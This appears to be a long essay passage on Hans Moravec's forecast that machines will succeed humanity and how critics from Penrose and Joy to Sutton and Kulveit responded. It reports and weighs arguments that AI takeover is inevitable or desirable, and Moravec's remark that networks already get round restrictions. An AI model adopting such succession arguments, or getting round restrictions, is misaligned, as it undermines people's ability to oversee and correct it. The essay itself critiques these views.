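Moravec stopped writing and speaking about these questions in public a few years after *Robot* appeared. Gwern notes that he agreed to an interview in April 2026, after almost two decades. 虎嗅网 describes him as 77, retired, and living in Pennsylvania with an illness that weakens his muscles, delighted to watch AI progress without having to do any of the work. He spends much of the day talking to ChatGPT about nuclear power and starship design. He thinks AI is broadly on the course he predicted and will not take much longer.

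Moravec admits that he made one large mistake in expecting engineers to build machine minds from modules that permitted or forbade particular kinds of behaviour, which would have let people determine every detail of the machines' motives. Neural networks had seemed to him like the bamboo control towers of a cargo cult, an imitation of something the builders did not understand. But they worked, and their motives emerge from training rather than design. He now says that people will have to make way for the networks anyway, and that restrictions will not hold very well, judging by how the networks already get round them.

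This removes much of the support for his claim about values. In 1995 he told Platt that the robots would be "in our thrall" and that their goals would imitate human goals. He no longer believes people can write those goals, yet he remains untroubled, so his calm can no longer depend on human control over them.

The remaining premise takes a very long view of evolution. 虎嗅网 reports that Moravec recalled a debate in Germany with the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who said that Moravec was in effect talking about the genocide of biological humans. Moravec remembered thinking that no species lasts forever. That is true, but it doesn't justify ending one, just as the fact that everyone dies doesn't justify murder. A typical mammal species also lasts something like a million years, and *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, so dying out this century would be early even for a natural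 extinction.

Moravec has not withdrawn his ideas, though he seems slightly embarrassed by his old excitement and says he could occasionally be a little manic. He does not want to be uploaded. Even in the 1990s he didn't expect to live long enough for it, and he now thinks it sounds uncomfortable and rather painful.

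## How Moravec became an example for writers on AI risk

Moravec's calm disturbed his early critics at least as much as his forecast did. In the *New Yorker*, Leithauser contrasted *Mind Children* with the many popular books about disappearing species, because Moravec was announcing new forms of life. Platt collected stronger reactions, including one reviewer's complaint of "irresponsible optimism" and a comparison with *Mein Kampf*.

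### Penrose on what Moravec took for granted

The Oxford mathematician Roger Penrose wrote one of the most detailed early replies, a review for The New York Review of Books titled *Matter Over Mind* (Penrose, 1990). His main complaint was that Moravec did not separate established science from "wild speculation". Moravec's largest unstated assumption was strong AI, the view that all thinking is computation and that anything running the right computation is conscious.

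Penrose described two alternatives. The philosopher John Searle held that a computer might imitate everything a brain does without being aware of anything. Penrose thought that conscious thinking involves physical processes that no computer can imitate, and had just published *The Emperor's New Mind* to argue for this.

If strong AI is right, Penrose conceded, people will eventually have to face something like the future Moravec described in *Mind Children*, though perhaps not within forty years. If Searle is right, machines could take over just as quickly, but the robots ruling the planet would have no feelings. If Penrose is right, computers will never achieve real understanding and people will continue to guide society.

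Penrose's own prediction looks weak in December 2026. He could still deny that AI systems understand what they do, but they no longer seem to need understanding in his sense to take over skilled work such as programming. This doesn't affect Searle's possibility, because a machine's ability to do a job doesn't show whether it feels anything.

Penrose twice called the robot surgeon "horrific", and he gave a reason to distrust the patient's button. He argued that many brain regions work so subtly that the patient might not notice when a small part stopped contributing. As the surgeon removed more, less of the patient would remain to notice anything. Awareness could fade as it does when someone falls asleep, without the patient ever objecting.

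Penrose also attacked Moravec's suggestion that future computers could work out the past in complete detail, much as astronomers calculate where a planet used to be, and bring back everyone who had ever lived. This promise mattered a good deal to Moravec's optimism, and he later told Platt that robots were far more likely to resurrect people than people's biological children were. Penrose called the idea a total misconception, because no computer could be powerful enough and nobody could measure the present accurately enough. Small errors grow quickly in such a calculation. If an error doubles with each step into the past, it is about a quadrillion times larger after fifty steps.

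Moravec's "equanimity" about losing control of evolving software alarmed Penrose. He wrote that natural selection among living things has operated for billions of years, and that he could hardly imagine trusting a new version of it inside computers. The newness of the computer version is a good reason to expect surprises, but natural selection among living things was never safe for species either, and most of them have gone extinct.

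### Weizenbaum and the image of man

The comparison with *Mein Kampf* came from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had fled Nazi Germany in 1936. He was famous for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, Pörksen asked him to explain the analogy.

Weizenbaum saw common ground between Moravec's ideas and Nazism in a low view of human beings and the fantasy of a perfect new man who must be created at all costs, though he did not accuse Moravec of being a Nazi. He added that in Moravec's postbiological society, man has disappeared by the time this perfection arrives. Nazi propaganda had portrayed Jews as vermin, which helped murderers deny that their victims were human. Weizenbaum feared that describing people as "meat machines", a phrase he attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin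 Minsky, could also make their end seem bearable.

He thought it pointless to debate whether anyone could build Moravec's robots, which he expected to be many generations away if they were possible at all. He worried that books like *Mind Children*, backed by the prestige of Harvard University Press, were already damaging how people saw themselves. He accepted that scientists need mechanical comparisons, but objected to the claim that a person is nothing more than an information-processing system.

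The analogy is unfair to Moravec in an important respect. The Nazis chose people to murder, whereas Moravec wanted a comfortable pension for everyone and expected machines to preserve whatever people valued. Weizenbaum also gave no evidence that viewing people as machines makes anyone crueller. A surgeon can think of the heart as a pump and still care about the patient. But Weizenbaum's fear that describing people this way would make the end of humanity seem bearable does fit Moravec, who told Platt that the takeover would be "swift and painless".

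Progress in AI has also affected Weizenbaum's objection differently from Penrose's. Penrose defended human beings partly by pointing to something he thought computers could not do. Weizenbaum warned against this strategy because it measures people against machines. If human dignity never depended on outperforming computers at chess or mathematics, no advance in AI can take it away.

### Hayles and Dery on leaving the body

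In the 1990s, literary and cultural critics began writing about Moravec's robot surgeon. N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who had also trained in chemistry, wrote that her book *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) began with "a roboticist's dream that struck me as a nightmare". She could not see how someone of Moravec's obvious intelligence believed that a mind could move to a completely different medium and remain the same.

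Hayles called the surgeon story the "Moravec test" and treated it as the successor to the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Turing wanted to show that a machine could think, while Moravec wanted to show that it could hold a human consciousness. She argued that both tests leave the body out at the start, and that a reader who accepts this step has already accepted most of the conclusion.

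Hayles traced the step to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who defined information in the 1940s by how improbable a message is, regardless of what it means. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit, however important the question is. The definition is useful to telephone engineers because it ignores meaning and works for any kind of wire. Hayles objected that later thinkers extended it to consciousness, for which meaning and the body may be essential.

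This shows that Shannon's theory doesn't support uploading, but Moravec didn't need it to. The surgeon he imagined reproduces what the brain tissue does, not just a measure of its information. Moravec also gave his uploads simulated bodies, so he and Hayles disagree less about whether a mind needs a body than about whether a simulated body would be enough.

Hayles also objected, unlike the many critics who accused Moravec of abandoning the human being, that he had kept too much of a particular idea of one. This was the independent individual who owns himself and controls everything by his own will. In Moravec's story, this individual chooses to be uploaded and gains immortality through his mastery of technology. Hayles preferred to see thinking as something that people already share with their tools. She cited Edwin Hutchins's study of ship navigation, where the crew, charts and instruments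 work out the ship's position together. When the steering on one navy vessel failed, the crew arrived at a new way of working before any of them understood what it was.

On this view, people can form partnerships with intelligent machines without ruling them or giving way to them. Hayles therefore also disagreed with Weizenbaum, who insisted that people must reserve judgement for themselves. But her example does not answer the question that most worried him, because a chart has no interests of its own and cannot decide to do without the crew.

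In a later essay for Metanexus, *H-: Wrestling with Transhumanism*, Hayles admitted that she had naively believed she had disposed of such ideas for good. Transhumanism, the movement that wants to overcome human limits through technology, had since gained far more followers. She also questioned the phrase "mind children", arguing that human feelings for children evolved through millions of years of biological reproduction and that Moravec simply assumed people would feel the same love and pride for machines. She contrasted his view with Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, in which people enslave the androids that are about to succeed them and cling to every remaining sign of their own superiority.

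The journalist Mark Dery interviewed Moravec for his book *Escape Velocity* (1996) and asked about the social and economic consequences for ordinary people. Moravec replied that it did not matter what people did, because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Unhappy lives and horrible deaths had always been part of life on Earth, he said, and what counted in the long run was what was left over.

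Dery regarded this kind of thinking as religion expressed in technical terms. In *Building a Progressive, Pragmatic Futurism*, Lovink (1996) asked him about Moravec, Vernor Vinge and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler in connection with his phrase "a theology of the ejector seat". Dery used the phrase for the belief that technology will lift people out of history, so they need not repair the world they live in. Kirkus Reviews identified the "body loathing" of such writers as another of his main targets. He wanted people to discuss technology in "the noisy, dirty here and now" instead of trusting the market or waiting for a final escape.

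Moravec's remark about the rocket is hard to reconcile with the plans for a universal pension that he was working on in the same years. Perhaps he wanted people to be comfortable but did not think their comfort mattered much on the scale of the universe. A critic could quote either the remark or the pension plans, but the remark was more memorable.

### Joy's two witnesses

Reviews of *Robot* in 1999 were often uneasy. New York Press (1999) reported Moravec's advice that humans "gracefully retire", and a reviewer for the magazine F&SF had expected the book to be inspiring but found it unsettling. The following year, Bill Joy brought that unease to a far larger audience with an essay in *Wired* that reprinted Moravec's account of robots pricing people out of existence.

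Joy dated his own alarm to autumn 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a technology conference. Kurzweil was arguing with Searle about whether people would become robots or merge with them. He gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which contained a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, about a world where machines do everything better than people. The book didn't identify Kaczynski as the author until the following page. His bombs had killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends.

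Kaczynski considered two ways such a world might develop. In the first, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better. No one seizes or surrenders power, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to run, and switching it off would be suicide. In the second, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs everyone else. It might kill the rest, persuade them to have fewer children until they die out, or look after them kindly. The people in its care would be safe, healthy and supplied with hobbies, but Kaczynski thought they would have the status of domestic animals.

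Joy called Kaczynski's crimes murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in this argument. He began showing friends the passage and watching their reactions when they learned who had written it. Then he found *Robot*, which gave him more material to show them and which he considered "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument".

The pairing is effective because the two men describe similar worlds, with Moravec's pensioners closely resembling the contented people in Kaczynski's story. Readers who might have dismissed the forecast as the fantasy of a violent enemy of technology now heard it from a leading roboticist who looked forward to the future Kaczynski hated and was trying to bring it about.

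Joy presented Moravec's proposals selectively. He included Moravec's statement that governments could tax the robots and support people "in high style", and he mentioned laws that would require robot companies to be "nice". But he left out how these laws would work, including the built-in penalties and the police and antitrust clauses. He also quoted Moravec on how dangerous a human could become "once transformed into an unbounded superintelligent robot", without explaining that Moravec wanted to make such people leave Earth.

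Joy was right about Moravec's long-term forecast. Moravec had already agreed with Platt that the arrangement was unstable, and he expected machines from space to end it sooner or later. But Joy was less fair about the period before that. Moravec had thought about it in some detail, and a fuller account would have made him look more careful.

Joy's best objection to Moravec's built-in laws came from his own work. He had spent twenty-five years on computer networks and had helped write a version of the Unix operating system, and he was still trying to make software reliable. In his experience, people "tend to overestimate our design abilities", and Moravec's laws relied heavily on those abilities.

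Joy did not accept that uploading would make up for the loss. He thought a robotic existence would be so unlike a human one that "the robots would in no sense be our children". When he raised his worries with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Moravec had said much the same to Platt. Joy saw the gradual pace as part of the danger, because people who accept each small step may never decide whether they want the final result.

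### Relinquishment

Joy widened the argument to genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He wrote that a bomb explodes only once, but a robot or engineered organism that can copy itself may become many. He also thought that knowledge alone would be enough to use these technologies, without the rare materials or large facilities that nuclear weapons had at first required. Small groups or even individuals might then cause destruction that had once required a state.

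Joy considered two other ways out and rejected both. People could spread into space, but most of them would be left behind, and the machines might follow the rest. They could also build defences, such as the artificial immune system Drexler had suggested against runaway nanotechnology. Joy feared that such a system would itself attack living things, as a human immune system sometimes attacks the body. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

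Joy's main precedent for giving up dangerous research was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He said much less about the Soviet Union's secret violation of the biological weapons treaty. He recognized that enforcement would be difficult. Companies were developing the new technologies for ordinary customers, so inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden from permitted research inside private businesses, on a scale nobody had attempted. Joy suggested new protections for trade secrets in return for openness. He also suggested an oath for scientists and engineers, like the one doctors take, which would require them to refuse dangerous work and report it, even at great personal sacrifice.

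Joy took his warning from the Manhattan Project. Its scientists had started work for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. When Germany surrendered, some thought the work should perhaps stop, but J. Robert Oppenheimer argued for continuing, and Joy suspected that the real reason was momentum. He believed that people in 2000 had less excuse, since they were not at war and faced no implacable enemy, but were driven by habit, profit and curiosity.

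This directly answers Moravec, who had argued since 1978 that any society that stopped would lose to its rivals. Joy called an arms race perhaps the greatest risk, because such races are very hard to end, and he wanted agreements in place before one began. Such agreements were easier to imagine in 2000 than in 2026, with American and Chinese companies competing openly.

Joy was also partly wrong to think that AI would require only knowledge. Training the most capable models also takes huge numbers of scarce chips, so governments could monitor it more easily than research in a small laboratory. But once a company has published a model, anyone with enough computers can run a copy, which is much closer to the situation Joy described.

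### What Vinge, the textbook, Bostrom and Yudkowsky took from him

Joy used Moravec's picture of the future. Several other writers who thought about advanced AI were more interested in his numbers and thought experiments.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, cited *Mind Children* in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) as evidence that computer hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades. He predicted, mainly from this trend, that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He agreed with Moravec that competition would defeat attempts to forbid it, because anyone who held back would only ensure that someone else developed it first. But he did not share Moravec's optimism, and listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible results. Two years later he told Platt that Moravec was beyond the "wildest extremes"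 of other technological optimists, and quickly added that he meant this as praise.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discuss Moravec in the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, for a different reason. The third edition (2010) describes the "brain prosthesis experiment", in which surgeons gradually replace a person's neurons with electronic devices that behave identically, so the person's outward behaviour doesn't change. Russell and Norvig note that the philosopher Clark Glymour introduced the idea in the 1970s, but they associate it mainly with Moravec. Moravec was certain that the person's consciousness wouldn't change either, while John Searle was equally certain that it would vanish. Searle imagined a patient who goes blind while hearing his own voice report that he can see.

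In the textbook's example, the patient says "I'm awake and feel fine" both before and after the operation. If consciousness caused the first report, something that does the same job must have caused the second, which suggests that the electronic brain is also conscious. Anyone who denies this has to say either that consciousness never affected the patient's behaviour or that the operation is impossible. Penrose, who doubted that a computer could reproduce the brain's behaviour, would have chosen the second answer. Russell later became one of the best-known writers on the danger of losing control of AI, but the textbook used Moravec here to explain a problem about minds, not to give a warning.

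Nick Bostrom used Moravec's hardware estimates in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He reported Moravec's figure of about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second for the human brain and compared it with his own estimate of about 10<sup>17</sup>, based on counting neurons and their connections. He also cited both of Moravec's books in *The Future of Human Evolution*.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had used evolution to argue that human-level AI was feasible. They reasoned that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers with foresight should be able to do it too. Bostrom replied, as he had before, that intelligent observers can only find themselves on planets where evolution produced intelligence. Human existence is therefore weak evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

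Moravec's example of the octopus is a partial answer, which Bostrom and Carl Shulman had examined in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). People were bound to find that their own ancestors had evolved intelligence, but nothing guaranteed that octopuses and crows would evolve it independently. This defends Moravec's argument for moderate intelligence, but not for human-level intelligence.

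Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) uses Moravec as its first example of a mistaken way to forecast AI. It opens with an invented conversation between Yudkowsky and the Moravec of 1988, who uses the brain's computing power to predict when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky objects that engineers may use computing power very differently from a brain, so the brain's computing power is a poor guide to how much they will need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted the date of human-level AI by asking when computers would have 20 watts of electricity. Yudkowsky's essay on the fragility of human values does not name Moravec, although it opposes a very similar view.

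The 20-watt example is a good reason not to treat the brain's capacity as a threshold. It is less convincing against Moravec's broader belief that more computing power would produce more intelligence, since AI companies later made much of their progress by adding computing power. Gwern considers Moravec vindicated and became eager to interview him after writing an essay on how larger networks acquire new abilities.

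### The convenience of a cheerful opponent

Anyone who warns that machines may replace humanity has to persuade people that it could happen and that it would be bad. Moravec was useful on both points because he agreed with the critics that it could happen but not that it would be bad. A critic could quote him for the forecast, as Joy did, and spend the rest of the argument on whether to welcome it.

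Moravec was also a counterexample to the common reply that nobody would be foolish enough to build machines that might displace everyone. He expected the machines to do so, believed he was helping to bring them about, and was pleased. His example illustrated the danger that a maker might get what he wanted, whereas warnings about AI often describe accidents in which a machine does something its makers never wanted. Dan Hendrycks later made a similar Darwinian forecast but treated it as a reason to restrain competition.

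Moravec's agreement with Joy was not independent confirmation, though it could look that way coming from an opponent. An enthusiast has his own reasons to believe that machines will soon be powerful, and Joy had no separate evidence for the date, since he relied on the same growth in computing power as Moravec and Kurzweil. Readers who already thought the forecast was science fiction could reject both Joy's warning and Moravec's celebration, and Penrose's review gave them some grounds for doing so.

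The dispute continues in much the same terms. One of Gwern's questions for Moravec, as revised by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, is whether researchers like Yudkowsky who want AI to share human values are "defending value, defending primates, or confusing the two".

### The defenders of succession

Moravec's most prominent intellectual heir is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, Sutton quoted a passage from *Robot* in which Moravec calls the machines humanity's progeny and advises people to give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". In his well-known essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argued that AI methods that use more computing power keep outperforming others. This is close to another of Moravec's beliefs, but the essay does not cite him.

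In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave four reasons to think that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation decides for humanity as a whole how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concluded that power will pass to AI or to people whom AI has enhanced. The argument is more orderly than Moravec's but has a similar gap. The countries that joined the Montreal Protocol needed to agree only about refrigerant gases, not about how to run the world. Intelligence also brings power less reliably than the fourth reason suggests, at least among people, since the cleverest often work for someone else. A much larger difference in intelligence might matter more, as it does between humans and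 other apes.

Sutton told Patel that people can choose to regard the machines as their offspring and take pride in them, or to see them as strangers and be horrified. If this is a choice, regarding the machines as offspring cannot show that succession would be good, and it does not affect how the machines will treat people.

Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research firm Emerj, sets a condition for humanity's successors that Moravec did not. He defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that a person would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and able to keep developing and exploring. Because a machine could fail this test, Faggella opposes a reckless race to build posthuman intelligence and supports international coordination.

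Moravec used the phrase "worthy successor" thirty years before Faggella did. In *The Age of Robots*, he wrote that once robots could reason like humans, humanity would, from one point of view, "have produced a worthy successor". He was describing what the robots' arrival would mean, and he proposed no test they had to pass. The shared phrase does not prove that Faggella borrowed it from him.

Faggella's condition improves the case for succession because it removes the duty to applaud whatever competition produces. But his definition depends on what a particular person would gladly prefer, and people would disagree. If a laboratory's founders judged their machine worthy and most of the world did not, the definition would give no way to decide whose judgement should count, even though everyone would have to live with the result.

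Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers who warned that people could gradually lose influence to AI, asks why the idea of machines replacing humanity attracts followers. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), he starts with people who feel uncomfortable because they build AI while believing that it may be very dangerous. They can stop, live with the discomfort, or adopt a belief that removes it, such as the belief that replacement by machines is noble or inevitable. Kulveit expects cultural evolution to favour such beliefs because they relieve distress, whether or not they are true.

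Moravec fits Kulveit's account only in part. He was devoted to robots from childhood and seems to have had little distress to relieve. When Platt asked why he was so happy about human transcendence, he joked that his endorphin levels might have been wrong from an early age. Explaining why people like a belief also does not show that the belief is false. The same method would apply to Kulveit's own side, since frightening stories also spread well. His account is most useful as a reason for AI builders to check their arguments for succession with particular care, since they stand to gain from the conclusion.

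### The dispute of November 2026

By late 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were arguing in public about how much power people should hand over to AI. Axios (2026) reported on 25 November, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

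Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

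The views that Axios attributed to the employees fall well short of Moravec's. People can let a machine make decisions without wanting it to replace them, and a passenger in a self-driving car can still choose the destination. Amodei's distinction is clear in that case but harder to apply to the slow process in the passage that so troubled Joy, in which people hand over one decision at a time because the machine decides better. Drafting a budget, choosing which companies to inspect and advising a minister are all tasks, and together they make up a good part of governing. Whether people remain in charge then depends on whether they can take those tasks back.
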